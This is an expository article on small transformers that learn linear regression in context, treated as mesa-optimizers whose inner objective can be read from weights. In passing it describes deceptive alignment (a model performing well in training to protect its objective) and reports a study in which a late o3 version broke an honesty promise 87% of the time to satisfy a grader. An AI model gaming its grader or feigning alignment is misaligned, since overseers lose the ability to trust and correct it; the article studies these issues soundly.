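# Transformers That Solve Linear Regression in Context as Mesa-Optimizers with a Known Objective

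## Linear regression in context and the idea of a mesa-optimizer

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind today's large language models. Training sets its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, and they normally stay fixed afterward. A trained transformer can still pick up a task from its input. If the input lists a few French words with their English translations and ends on another French word, a language model will usually continue with the translation. Researchers call this in-context learning, in which predictions improve with the examples in the input while the weights do not change. Any learning happens during the forward pass, the single run of computation from input to output.

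It is hard to say what computation a language model performs when it learns in context. Researchers have therefore studied in-context learning in small transformers trained on linear regression, a problem whose good solutions are known exactly. In the simplest of these networks, the forward pass amounts to one step of gradient descent on a squared-error loss, and anyone who has the weights can work out which loss. This connects the networks to a worry in AI safety. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term mesa-optimizer for a trained network that itself runs an optimization process, possibly toward an objective other than the one used in training. For most networks, nobody knows whether such an objective exists, but the regression transformers are among the few cases where researchers can write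 it down.

### The regression task

Several later studies follow the setup of Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*. For each input sequence they drew a hidden vector $w$ of 20 numbers from a standard Gaussian distribution. They drew input vectors $x_1, \dots, x_k$ from the same distribution and computed a label $y_i = w^\top x_i$ for each. The network receives

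$$(x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2, \dots, x_k, y_k, x_{\text{query}})$$

and has to output the number $w^\top x_{\text{query}}$. The example pairs are the context and the last vector is the query. The hidden $w$ never appears in the input, and the next sequence has a new one, so anything the network worked out about the last rule is useless for the next.

The network was a 12-layer transformer of the GPT-2 family with 9.5 million parameters, trained from random weights and without any text. It predicted the label of each $x$ from the pairs before it, and the training loss was the mean squared error of these predictions. Training ran for 500,000 steps with 64 new sequences per step, so it covered about 32 million different rules.

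Garg and colleagues scaled the error so that always answering zero gives an error of 1. Twenty noiseless examples determine a 20-dimensional rule, so an exact method would have no error after seeing them. The network's error was 0.02 with 20 examples and 0.0006 with 40. Memorizing the training rules cannot explain this accuracy, because even the best match among all 32 million would leave an error of about 0.2. When Garg and colleagues trained on only 10,000 distinct rules, the network did about as well as before, although the best stored rule would have left an error of around 0.5. The network must therefore be computing the rule, or something equivalent to it, from the context.

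The computation also carries over to some inputs unlike those in training. When all 40 context inputs were confined to one orthant (every coordinate keeps a fixed sign) and the query was almost always outside it, the error was still only 0.004. But when the inputs were scaled up by a factor of three, the error with 40 examples rose to 0.58. Scaling would not have affected exact least squares, so the network does not perform exact least squares on every input.

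### Least squares, ridge regression and a gradient step

Write the $n$ context inputs as the rows of a matrix $X$ and their labels as a vector $y$. The usual measure of how badly a candidate $w$ fits the context is

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{2n}\lVert Xw - y\rVert^2 .$$

Least squares picks the $w$ that makes this as small as possible:

$$\hat w = (X^\top X)^{-1} X^\top y .$$

With fewer examples than dimensions the inverse does not exist and infinitely many vectors fit perfectly. The usual convention then takes the shortest.

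Ridge regression adds a penalty $\lambda \lVert w\rVert^2$ to the sum of squared errors, which pulls the answer toward zero:

$$\hat w_\lambda = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top y .$$

The choice of the penalty $\lambda$ is an assumption about which tasks are likely. Zhao (2026) explains in *From Approximation to Emergence* that if the rules come from a Gaussian distribution and the labels carry Gaussian noise, ridge regression gives the average of all rules weighted by their probability given the data. When the noise has variance $\sigma^2$ and each component of $w$ has variance $\tau^2$, the right penalty is $\lambda = \sigma^2/\tau^2$. *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression* (2026) shows that a flat prior, which treats every rule as equally plausible beforehand, gives ordinary least squares.

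Gradient descent does not solve for the minimum. It starts somewhere and moves downhill, with a learning rate $\eta$ that sets the length of the step:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \frac{\eta}{n} X^\top (X w_t - y).$$

If it starts from $w_0 = 0$, the prediction for a query $x_\star$ after one step is

$$x_\star^\top w_1 = \frac{\eta}{n} \sum_{i=1}^n y_i \,\langle x_i, x_\star\rangle .$$

Each label counts in proportion to the inner product of its input with the query.

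Suppose the context is the one-dimensional pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the query is 3. Least squares finds $w = 2$ and predicts 6. Ridge regression with $\lambda = 1$ predicts 5. One gradient step from zero with $\eta = 0.1$ reaches only $w = 0.5$ and predicts 1.5. Outputs therefore give some evidence about the procedure that produced them. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022) made such comparisons and found that the predictions of trained transformers moved between those of gradient descent, ridge regression and exact least squares as network depth and data noise changed. However, different procedures can also produce the same outputs. With $\eta = 0.4$, the single gradient step in the example gives exactly $w = 2$, so on that context its predictions match those of least squares for every query.

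### Attention with and without the softmax

A transformer holds one vector, or token, for each position in its input, and attention layers are where information passes between positions. Three learned matrices turn every token into a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. (The query vector belongs to the attention layer; the query of the regression task is the $x$ whose label is missing.) Zhao compares them to a request, an address and the content stored at that address. To update a token with query vector $q$, a standard layer compares $q$ with every key $k_i$ by an inner product, turns the scores into weights with the softmax function, and sums the values:

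$$\sum_i \alpha_i v_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\exp(k_i^\top q)}{\sum_j \exp(k_j^\top q)} .$$

The layer then adds the result to the old token. Full transformers run several of these computations, called heads, in parallel in each layer, and alternate attention with small feedforward networks that process each token separately.

The softmax makes all weights non-negative and makes them sum to 1, so a head returns a weighted average of the values. The exponential also sharpens differences between scores, which lets a head single out one item among many. Linear self-attention leaves the softmax out and uses the raw inner products as weights. Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, show what follows from this. The sum can be regrouped as

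$$\sum_i v_i\,(k_i^\top q) = \Big(\sum_i v_i k_i^\top\Big)\, q ,$$

and the bracket is a matrix whose size does not grow with the number of examples. The whole context ends up compressed into it. The price is the loss of sharp retrieval, and language models built on the plain linear version perform clearly worse.

For regression, averaging the labels can be a limitation. In the example above, the right answer, 6, is larger than both labels in the context, so no weighted average of 2 and 4 can reach it without later rescaling, whereas a sum can because its weights need not add up to 1. If the keys are the context inputs, the values are the labels and the query vector is $x_\star$, linear attention returns $\sum_i y_i \langle x_i, x_\star\rangle$, which is the prediction after one gradient step except for the factor $\eta/n$. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald,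 Niklasson and colleagues (2023) built on this match and found that training a single linear attention layer also leads to it.

### Optimizers inside networks

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that searches through a space of possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score well on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". A system that gets good results without such a search is not an optimizer. For example, a bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it runs no search; its designer did the searching. The algorithm that trains a neural network is an optimizer, because it searches through possible weights for ones that lower a loss. Hubinger and colleagues call this algorithm the base optimizer and its loss the base objective. If the trained network is itself an optimizer, they call it a mesa-optimizer (from a Greek word for "below", as the counterpart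 of "meta") and call what it optimizes its mesa-objective, or inner objective.

They also give a reason to expect such networks. Suppose a task comes in $N$ versions that each need a different solution. Training can spend its effort $P$ on preparing solutions in advance, but it has to spread that effort over all $N$. Or it can pay a one-off cost $f(x)$ for a network that does an amount $x$ of optimization itself whenever a version comes up. The effort that reaches each version is then

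$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x ,$$

and as $N$ grows only the second term matters. In-context regression is close to an ideal case, since every sequence brings a new rule and, as the memory calculation above showed, even 32 million stored rules would do badly. Strictly, the argument favours doing the work at run time, and a network could do that by evaluating a formula without searching for anything. Whether the regression networks deserve the name optimizer is in dispute for related reasons.

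The safety problem arises because training scores a network on its outputs and not on its inner objective, so the base and inner objectives "only have to agree on the training data" (*Deep Learning for Physicists*, 2026). Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent trained to reach the door in mazes where every door is red. An agent that seeks doors and one that seeks red things get identical scores. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, the second agent will walk competently to the furniture. Its abilities carry over to the new maze, but its objective was already wrong during training. Hubinger and colleagues call an objective that matches only on the training data pseudo-aligned, and they call the task of closing the gap between the base and inner objectives the inner alignment problem. They worry most about deceptive alignment, in which a network understands that it is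 in training and performs well to keep its own objective from being changed.

### Two losses in one network

Both objectives in the regression setting are squared errors, which makes them easy to confuse. The base objective is a function of the network's weights $\theta$. It averages the error on the query over a stream of tasks $\tau$, each with its own context $C_\tau$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_\tau\big[(\hat y_\theta(C_\tau, x_{\tau,\star}) - y_{\tau,\star})^2\big].$$

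The inner loss is the $L(w)$ of the earlier formulas. It measures how well a linear rule $w$ fits the labelled examples in one context, excluding the query. This loss varies with $w$, which exists, if at all, only in the network's activations during a forward pass. Training lowers the outer loss over hundreds of thousands of steps, whereas the finished network would lower the inner loss each time it reads a new sequence, with its weights frozen.

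A low inner loss does not guarantee a low base loss. If the labels are noisy, a rule that fits the context perfectly also fits the noise, and ridge regression will predict the query better. Training on noisy tasks should therefore favour a network whose inner loss includes a penalty. Garg and colleagues trained a network on noiseless tasks and then tested it on noisy ones. Over most context lengths, its errors followed those of plain least squares, including a peak near 20 examples, where least squares is known to do badly. A suitable ridge penalty would have given better predictions. The network behaved as though it had kept the objective that suited its training tasks, even though the tasks had changed. This resembles the red-door agent, but is harmless. The evidence comes only from the network's outputs, so it does not establish what the network computes.

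Deceptive alignment has no counterpart in this setting. According to Hubinger and colleagues, it requires an inner objective that extends across weight updates, but the loss here covers only a single context.

### Recovering an objective

Objective recovery means inferring which objective a network optimizes from its behaviour, activations or weights. Behaviour is the easiest of these to obtain. Inverse reinforcement learning uses it to look for a reward function under which the observed actions would be good choices. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) applied this method to language models trained on human feedback and ran into non-identifiability, which means that different reward functions can explain the same behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a button that always turns on a lamp ten seconds later. An agent whose objective is to press the button and one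 whose objective is to light the lamp behave the same as long as the wiring doesn't change. They therefore distinguish the behavioural objective, which an observer reconstructs from actions, from the mesa-objective, which the network uses, and they hope for interpretability methods that can find the mesa-objective by examining the network's internals.

Any such method needs testing on networks where the answer is known. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) provides a recent example from much larger models. It tests whether language models learn to satisfy the grader, the automated process that scores their outputs, when that conflicts with what developers want. The method changes what a model believes about the grader by training it further on invented documents, then checks whether its behaviour changes to match. A late version of OpenAI's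 o3 model, from a training run without safety training, broke an explicit promise of honesty 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

Before applying the method to o3, Højmark and colleagues tested it on models they had trained to please one party, such as the grader or the users. The first version failed, which nobody could have noticed by testing on o3 alone. The models' behaviour shifted by about the same amount whichever party the documents described, because the models took one party's wishes as a hint about another's. A second version, which sets two parties against each other, correctly identified the party each model had been trained to please.

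Interpretability researchers have met the same need by building their own test cases. *Tracr* (2023) compiles known programs into transformer weights, and *InterpBench* (2024) trains transformers to contain a known circuit while keeping their weights close to those of naturally trained ones. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tests behaviour, with 14 hidden tendencies planted across 56 language models for auditors to find.

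None of these test cases has an inner objective that is both learned in training and known. Someone who trains a model to please the grader knows the base objective, but the inner objective may differ from it. We know how a compiled program works internally, but training did not find it. In the simplest regression transformers, ordinary training produced the computation, and we can check the loss it reduces against the weights.

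## A single linear attention layer that takes one gradient step

Von Oswald and colleagues used the match between linear attention and a gradient step to construct a full set of weights for an attention layer, and compared these weights with trained ones. In the same year, three theoretical papers proved that, under certain assumptions about the data, such a step predicts as well as anything the layer can compute.

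### Moving the targets instead of the weights

Gradient descent changes $w$ and keeps the data fixed, but an attention layer has no obvious place to store $w$. It can only add something to each token, and the tokens in this task hold inputs and labels, so the construction takes the gradient step by changing the labels.

Starting from weights $w_0$, one step on the averaged squared error $L(w)$ changes the weights by

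$$\Delta w = -\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n (w_0^\top x_i - y_i)\,x_i .$$

After the step, the error on example $i$ is

$$(w_0+\Delta w)^\top x_i - y_i \;=\; w_0^\top x_i - (y_i - \Delta w^\top x_i).$$

Updating the weights, as on the left side, gives the same errors and therefore the same loss as keeping the old weights and changing the target to $y_i - \Delta w^\top x_i$, as on the right. If $w_0 = 0$, the new target is the label minus the model's prediction after the step.

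The query has no label, so the label slot of its token starts at $-w_0^\top x_\star$. The layer applies the same update as for every other token, subtracting $\Delta w^\top x_\star$, which leaves $-(w_0+\Delta w)^\top x_\star$. This is the negative of the updated prediction, so a final multiplication by −1 gives the prediction.

### The weights of the layer

Each token stacks an input on its label, $e_i = (x_i, y_i)$. Besides the key, query and value matrices, the layer has a projection matrix $P$, which transforms the summed values before the layer adds them to the token:

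$$e_j \leftarrow e_j + P\sum_{i=1}^n (W_V e_i)\,(W_K e_i)^\top (W_Q e_j).$$

The sum runs over the context tokens and leaves out the query. Von Oswald and colleagues chose these matrices, written here for labels that are single numbers:

$$W_K = W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0\\ w_0^\top & -1\end{pmatrix},\qquad P = \frac{\eta}{n}\,I .$$

The key and query matrices keep the input and erase the label, so the score between two tokens is the inner product of their inputs. The value matrix erases the input and writes $w_0^\top x_i - y_i$ into the label slot, which is the current error on example $i$. The projection matrix sets the length of the step. Multiplying everything out, the layer adds

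$$\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n (w_0^\top x_i - y_i)\,x_i^\top x_j = -\Delta w^\top x_j$$

to the label slot of token $j$ and nothing to its input. This is the change of target that the gradient step requires, and the same matrices make it for the context tokens and the query at once.

Take the context (1, 2), (2, 4) and the query 3 again, with starting weight 0 and step size 1/3. Ordinary gradient descent first computes the errors, −2 and −4. The gradient is the average of error times input, (−2·1 − 4·2)/2 = −5. The new weight is therefore 5/3, and the prediction for the query is 5.

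In the attention layer, the keys are 1 and 2 and the query vector is 3, so the scores are 3 and 6. The values are −2 and −4, and the factor in $P$ is (1/3)/2 = 1/6. The layer adds

$$\tfrac{1}{6}\,(-2\cdot 3 \;-\; 4\cdot 6) = -5$$

to the query's label slot, which started at 0. Reversing the sign gives 5, as before. The layer also changes the context labels, from 2 and 4 to 1/3 and 2/3. The loss falls from 5 to about 0.14, and it comes out the same whether one checks the new weight against the old labels or the old weight against the new labels.

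Linear attention can instead add up the products of values and keys first, −2·1 − 4·2 = −10, and multiply by the query vector afterward. Multiplying −10 by the factor 1/6 gives −5/3, which is the new weight, 5/3, with its sign reversed. In this layer, the matrix into which linear attention compresses its context is therefore the result of the gradient step.

Other weights produce the same output, which depends only on the products $PW_V$ and $W_K^\top W_Q$. Multiplying one product by a constant and dividing the other by it also leaves the output unchanged. Anyone comparing a trained layer with the construction has to allow for these equivalences.

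The construction needs attention without the softmax and tokens that already contain both an input and its label. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) restates the construction and warns against using it to explain in-context learning in practical transformers, which do not meet these conditions. The softmax may be the smaller obstacle, since *Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout* (2026) shows that, in the limit of long contexts, the predictions of a single softmax head also match those of one gradient step from zero, up to scale.

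### What training finds

A linear attention layer can take a gradient step, but training won't necessarily make it do so. To test this, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer from small random weights. The inputs had 10 coordinates, each drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and every context held 10 examples. The labels were noiseless and came from a new rule for each context. Each training step used 2,048 new contexts. The loss was the squared error on the query alone, so it did not reward the layer for resembling gradient descent.

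For comparison, they used the constructed layer with starting weight 0. Its only free parameter is the step size, which they set to the value with the lowest average error on 10,000 tasks. They compared the two layers on 10,000 validation tasks and repeated the training with 5 random seeds.

The trained layer reached the same loss as the gradient step and made almost identical predictions, but these results are evidence only about outputs.

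The second comparison was of sensitivities, which measure how much the prediction changes when each coordinate of the query changes. Because the prediction is linear in the query, the sensitivities are the weight vector that the layer has in effect fitted to the context. The vectors from the two layers had almost the same direction and length. Comparing these vectors is a stricter test than comparing single predictions because it covers every possible query for a given context. It doesn't show how the trained layer computes its vector, and von Oswald and colleagues note that the underlying algorithms could differ.

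They therefore compared the weights. To remove the scaling that has no effect, they divided the trained product $W_K^\top W_Q$ by the average of its diagonal and multiplied $PW_V$ by the same number. After this correction, the trained matrices looked the same by eye as the constructed ones. Averaging the two sets of matrices gave a layer with the same loss as either original, which one wouldn't expect if the two worked in different ways. The weight comparison bears most directly on the algorithm because a one-head linear layer contains nothing besides these two products. To the extent that they match the construction, the layer computes the same formula on every possible input, including untested ones.

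The remaining tests compared only outputs, but in conditions where different algorithms should give different results. One test varied the range of the inputs. As the inputs left the training range, the losses of the trained layer and the gradient step rose together. Exact least squares would have been unaffected, so this rules out a layer that does something closer to least squares and agrees with gradient descent only on the training tasks. The trained layer and the gradient step also agreed on inputs from Gaussian, exponential and Laplace distributions. Scaling the hidden rule is a less informative test, because least squares, ridge regression and a gradient step from zero all give predictions proportional to the labels, so the error of each grows in proportion to the rule.

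The last test applied the layer repeatedly, although it had been trained to run only once per context. Both the trained layer and the gradient step quickly diverged. The step length that works best on average for a single step is too long for some contexts, where repeating it makes the error grow. When von Oswald and colleagues shortened each update by a damping factor of 0.75, both methods lowered the loss steadily over 50 repetitions, and their losses matched. Repetition would magnify a small difference between the two update rules, so the match is good evidence that they are nearly the same. With other damping factors, gradient descent was slightly more robust.

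With some seeds, the training loss stayed almost flat for a long time before dropping suddenly to the level of gradient descent. Using two attention heads instead of one removed these delays. When von Oswald and colleagues trained on a fixed set of tasks instead of fresh ones, the layer did not match gradient descent with 128 tasks but matched it almost perfectly with several thousand.

### Why one step is the best the layer can do

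The experiment covers a few runs in one setting. A short calculation shows what the best layer should look like in a similar setting, where inputs and rules have $d$ coordinates from a standard Gaussian and there is no noise. Suppose the layer takes one step of length $\eta$ from zero, and let $S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i x_i^\top$ be the covariance of the inputs in the context. The step gives the weights $\eta S w$ in place of the true $w$. The average squared error on the query is

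$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert (I-\eta S)\,w\rVert^2 = d\left[\,1 - 2\eta + \eta^2\Big(1+\frac{d+1}{n}\Big)\right].$$

On average $S$ is the identity matrix. If it always were, a step of length 1 would recover the rule exactly. But a small sample has too much spread in some directions and too little in others, and the term $(d+1)/n$ measures the cost of this. The best step is shorter:

$$\eta^\star = \frac{1}{1+\frac{d+1}{n}} .$$

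With 10 coordinates and 10 examples, the best step size is 1/2.1, or about 0.48. This step leaves 52% of the squared error from always answering zero, whereas least squares would leave none. With 100 examples, the best step size is 0.90 and about 10% of the error remains, so the layer reduces its inner loss but does not come close to minimizing it.

This calculation assumes that the layer takes a gradient step and asks only how long the step should be. The harder part is to show that no other setting of the weights does better. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, proved this for noiseless labels, rules from a standard Gaussian, and inputs from a Gaussian with any covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The lowest training loss then belongs to a layer that takes one step of preconditioned gradient descent,

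$$w_1 = w_0 - A\,\nabla L(w_0), \qquad w_0 = 0,$$

where the matrix $A$, the preconditioner, replaces the single step size and allows a different step length in each direction. In the special case of unit covariance, $A$ is $\eta^\star$ times the identity, and the optimal layer is the one that von Oswald and colleagues constructed.

Unequal inputs call for a preconditioner because a plain gradient step distorts the rule. With a long context it gives roughly $\eta\,\Sigma w$, so it exaggerates the directions in which the inputs vary most. The inverse $\Sigma^{-1}$ would cancel this distortion. The optimal preconditioner is close to it, but not equal. In a principal direction of the inputs with variance $\lambda_i$, the step length is

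$$a_i = \frac{1}{\left(1+\frac1n\right)\lambda_i + \frac1n\sum_k \lambda_k}.$$

For example, suppose the inputs have two coordinates, with variances 4 and 1. With very long contexts, the step sizes are 0.25 and 1, the diagonal entries of $\Sigma^{-1}$. With 10 examples per context they are 0.20 and 0.63, and with 2 examples they are 0.12 and 0.25. Short contexts make the steps smaller and more alike because they give more weight to the sum of all variances, which is the same for every direction. Ahn and colleagues compare this term to a regularizer, which limits the fit when data are scarce.

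The layer stores $A$, up to sign and scale, in the part of $W_K^\top W_Q$ that acts on the inputs. Someone with access to the weights can therefore read $A$ and learn from it what inputs the layer was optimized for.

In *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023) added noise to the labels. With noise of variance $\sigma^2$ and rules drawn from a standard Gaussian, the best predictor is ridge regression with penalty $\sigma^2$. They showed that the training loss equals a constant plus the average squared distance between the ridge solution and the weights the layer effectively uses. Training therefore moves the layer toward ridge regression, but the layer cannot match it because ridge regression needs the inverse of a matrix that changes with every context, and a linear attention layer can only multiply and add.

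The closest it can come is a multiple of $X^\top y$, which is one gradient step from zero. The proof relies on two symmetries. Reversing the signs of the rule and the noise reverses all the labels, and this is as likely as the original. Rotating all the inputs also changes nothing in the data distribution, so no direction deserves special treatment. Together the symmetries eliminate every other combination of inputs and labels that the layer could use. The step size, for a loss summed over the examples instead of averaged, is

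$$\eta = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\hat w_{\sigma^2}^\top X^\top y]}{\mathbb{E}[\,\lVert X^\top y\rVert^2\,]},$$

where $\hat w_{\sigma^2}$ is the ridge solution. It is the number that brings $\eta X^\top y$ as close as possible to the ridge solution on average. The noise thus affects how long the step is but not its direction. (A ridge penalty has no gradient at $w=0$, so the step would be the same if the inner loss contained one.) A 2024 version of *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* states explicitly that many different weights reach the minimum, but all of them implement this one predictor.

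Mahankali and colleagues also found that the preconditioner depends on the rules as well as the inputs. When the rules have covariance $\Sigma^{-1}$, directions with large inputs have small coefficients, and every direction contributes equally to the labels. The optimal preconditioner is then exactly proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}$. For inputs with variances 4 and 1, it scales the gradient four times as much in the second direction as in the first, whatever the context length.

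Their last theorem changes the task so that the labels come from nonlinear functions, such as neural networks with random weights, whose distribution has the same two symmetries. The optimal layer still takes one gradient step on a linear least-squares loss, and only the step size changes. The base objective rewards accurate prediction of a nonlinear function, but the layer fits a linear rule because its architecture allows nothing more complicated. More training would not close this gap between the two objectives, because it comes from limited capacity.

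None of these theorems guarantees that training reaches the minimum. The training loss is not convex in the layer's weights, so gradient descent could in principle get stuck. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (Zhang, Frei and Bartlett, 2023) proves convergence in the setting of Ahn and colleagues for gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on the average loss over infinitely many tasks. Starting from suitable small weights, gradient flow converges to the same preconditioned step that Ahn and colleagues derived.

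The theorem's suitable starting point is a strong assumption. The entries that the final solution doesn't use begin at zero and stay there, and the remaining ones begin with matched sizes. The proof also merges the key and query matrices into one, whereas von Oswald and colleagues trained them separately. According to *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026), later work found that the two versions can follow very different paths during training. The theorem and the experiment therefore support each other but cover slightly different cases. The theorem holds for any input covariance but requires an idealized training process. The experiment used an ordinary optimizer and ordinary random weights, but only in a few settings.

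### A step size fixed by training

Training sets the step size to suit the training inputs, and the layer cannot adjust it afterward. Suppose we double every input in the worked example but keep the same rule. The context is now (2, 4), (4, 8) and the query is 6, so the correct answer is 12. With the same step size of 1/3, the new weight is 20/3 and the layer predicts 40.

The layer still takes a correct gradient step, but the step is too long. Doubling the inputs multiplies the curvature of the squared error by four. Any step size above 2 divided by the curvature overshoots the minimum so far that the loss goes up. This limit was 0.8 in the original context and is now 0.2, and the inner loss rises from 20 to about 109. Knowing the inner objective therefore doesn't guarantee that the network will lower it on unfamiliar inputs.

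Zhang and colleagues show that if all inputs grow by a factor $c$, the layer's predictions become about $c^2$ times too large when contexts are long. Least squares avoids this problem because it recomputes the inverse of $X^\top X$ for each context, and the inverse shrinks as the inputs grow, whereas the layer uses a fixed matrix $A$. The 12-layer transformer of Garg and colleagues also did badly on inputs three times as large as in training, but it cannot have been taking a single fixed step. Such a step would make the answers nine times too large and the squared error 64 times that of always answering zero, but the network's error was only 0.58.

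The layer is equally rigid when it receives more examples than it had in training. A layer trained on 10 examples with 10-dimensional inputs of unit variance has a step of 0.48, which is short because small samples are unreliable. With a practically unlimited number of examples, the step should be 1, but the layer still uses 0.48 and so predicts 48% of the right answer. In the analysis by Zhang and colleagues, one part of the error is inversely proportional to the length of the test context, while another depends only on the length of the training contexts and so remains however long the test context is.

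Other changes do little harm, including noisy labels, rules with larger or smaller weights, and, if the context is long, queries from a different distribution. In all these cases the context inputs keep the covariance that $A$ was made for. If the labels come from a nonlinear function and both the training and test contexts are long, the layer approximates the best linear fit.

Training the layer on inputs of many different sizes does not solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues gave each task its own variance in every direction, drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 1. Gradient flow again reaches the global minimum, but the layer still has a single $A$ for all tasks, and even at that minimum its prediction with long contexts is on average one third of the right answer. They also trained GPT-2-style transformers. Those trained on varied inputs handled large test inputs better than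 those trained on one covariance, but still did worse than least squares when the variance was nine times as large as in training.

The layer is also limited in where its gradient step can start. The construction allows any starting weight $w_0$, but the query's label slot must then begin at $-w_0^\top x_\star$. In all these experiments and theorems the slot begins at 0, so the step starts from $w_0 = 0$. This is not a problem as long as the rules are centred on zero. *In-Context Learning of a Linear Transformer Block* (Zhang, Wu and Bartlett, 2024) studied rules centred on a nonzero vector and proved that linear attention alone then has an error it cannot remove. Adding a linear feedforward layer brings the error close to the best achievable, and the optimal block takes one gradient step from a starting weight learned in training.

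## Several linear attention layers and a faster form of gradient descent

A single layer takes one gradient step and usually stops well short of the least-squares solution. Adding layers adds steps. After the first layer, each context label holds the remaining error, so a second layer with the same weights can take the next step. In the earlier worked example, where the right answer is 6, one layer predicts 5 and a second identical layer raises the prediction to 5.83.

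Von Oswald and colleagues trained such networks on the same noiseless tasks to see whether the networks would learn this repeated gradient step, but they learned a faster method.

### Two networks that beat gradient descent

One network was looped, applying a single layer twice with the same weights. Early in training, its sensitivities resembled those of two plain gradient steps. They later diverged from them, and the loss fell below that of gradient descent with a tuned step size. The other network had five layers, each with its own weights. Its loss was lower than that of five plain gradient steps and close to zero.

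The algorithm that did match both networks is a variant of gradient descent that von Oswald and colleagues named GD++. Each step updates the labels as before, but it also changes the inputs:

$$x_j \leftarrow H(X)\,x_j, \qquad H(X) = I - \gamma\sum_{i=1}^n x_i x_i^\top .$$

With the inputs as the columns of $X$, this is $I-\gamma XX^\top$, where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the change. The weights for GD++ differ little from those in the one-layer construction. The value matrix keeps the input instead of erasing it, and the projection matrix multiplies that part by $-\gamma$, so a single head updates inputs and labels together.

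### Why changing the inputs helps

Gradient descent is slow when the loss curves much more steeply in some directions than in others. The step has to be short enough for the steepest direction, and then it makes little progress in the flattest. Up to a constant factor, the curvatures are the eigenvalues of the matrix $\sum_i x_i x_i^\top$ in the formula for $H(X)$. Changing the inputs turns a curvature $\lambda$ into

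$$\lambda\,(1-\gamma\lambda)^2 ,$$

which shrinks large curvatures much more than small ones. With curvatures 1 and 0.1 and $\gamma = 0.3$, the new values are 0.49 and about 0.094, so their ratio falls from 10 to about 5.2. Suppose a network takes two steps of equal length. Plain gradient descent leaves at best 67% of the original error in these two directions. If the inputs change between the steps, the figure is 55%.

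GD++'s advantage grows quickly with depth, because each layer works on inputs that earlier layers have already evened out. After $K$ steps of plain gradient descent, the fraction of the error that remains in a direction is a polynomial of degree $K$ in that direction's curvature. With GD++ the degree is $(3^K-1)/2$, which is 121 for five layers. A higher-degree polynomial can stay near zero over a wider range of curvatures. *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* (Vladymyrov et al., 2024) proves that the number of GD++ steps needed grows only with the logarithm of the ratio between the largest and smallest curvature, as is typical of Newton's method.

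The change is harmful if $\gamma$ is too large, because it erases any direction whose curvature is exactly $1/\gamma$. Von Oswald and colleagues read $\gamma$ from the weights of looped networks trained with different context lengths. It was 0.179 for 10 examples, 0.099 for 25, 0.056 for 50 and 0.029 for 100. More examples increase the curvatures, so $\gamma$ has to fall. In each case, the largest curvature in 10,000 tasks stayed below $1/\gamma$.

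The new inputs do not give the network a new problem to solve. Applying a rule $w'$ to the changed inputs gives the same predictions as applying $Hw'$ to the original ones. Translated back to the original inputs, the next gradient step is

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\, H^2\, \nabla L(w),$$

which is preconditioned gradient descent on the old loss. In the one-layer network, training fixed the preconditioner once and for all. Here the network computes it from the context.

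### How close the match is

For the looped network, GD++ has two adjustable numbers, $\eta$ and $\gamma$. After tuning, GD++ matched the network's loss and almost exactly matched its sensitivities, and the two behaved similarly on inputs outside the training range. Averaging the trained weights with the constructed ones again did not worsen performance. On visual inspection, the weights of a network with three loops also show the expected pattern. Together, this evidence is nearly as strong as the evidence for one layer.

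The evidence for five untied layers is weaker. GD++ needed a separate step size and a separate $\gamma$ for each layer, 10 extra parameters in all. The sensitivities then agreed almost perfectly, but averaging the two sets of weights raised the loss for most seeds. Von Oswald and colleagues suspect that a change of scale in one layer can cancel a change in another, which their correction does not handle. They may well be right, but the five-layer network still lacks the check on its weights that made the one-layer case convincing.

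Untied layers also matched gradient descent less closely on shifted inputs, especially far from the training range. For networks deeper than two layers, von Oswald and colleagues clipped all token values to between −10 and 10 to keep training stable, and did the same for gradient descent. Clipping caps both losses, so agreement on very large inputs is weaker evidence of a match than it seems.

### Fitting GD++ after the fact

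One objection is that von Oswald and colleagues introduced GD++ only after plain gradient descent had failed. GD++ is not a standard method and has extra parameters to tune, so they may have searched until something fitted. It also seems odd that one-layer networks would learn plain gradient descent if training can find something better.

A one-layer network gains nothing from GD++. Each layer computes its label update from the inputs it receives, so transforming those inputs can only improve the label updates in later layers. As Ahn and colleagues note, the loss does not depend on how the last layer transforms the inputs. For the same reason, one of the 10 parameters in the five-layer fit has no effect on the prediction.

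Ten parameters are also few for a network of this size. Its tokens have 11 entries, so the two matrix products that determine each layer's output together contain 242 numbers, or 1,210 over five layers. More importantly, von Oswald and colleagues chose $\eta$ and $\gamma$ by training GD++ on the regression tasks, as they had trained the network, and not by fitting them to the network's outputs. GD++ could therefore have failed to match the network in sensitivities and on shifted inputs. The objection still applies to the form of the algorithm, which they chose after seeing plain gradient descent fall short.

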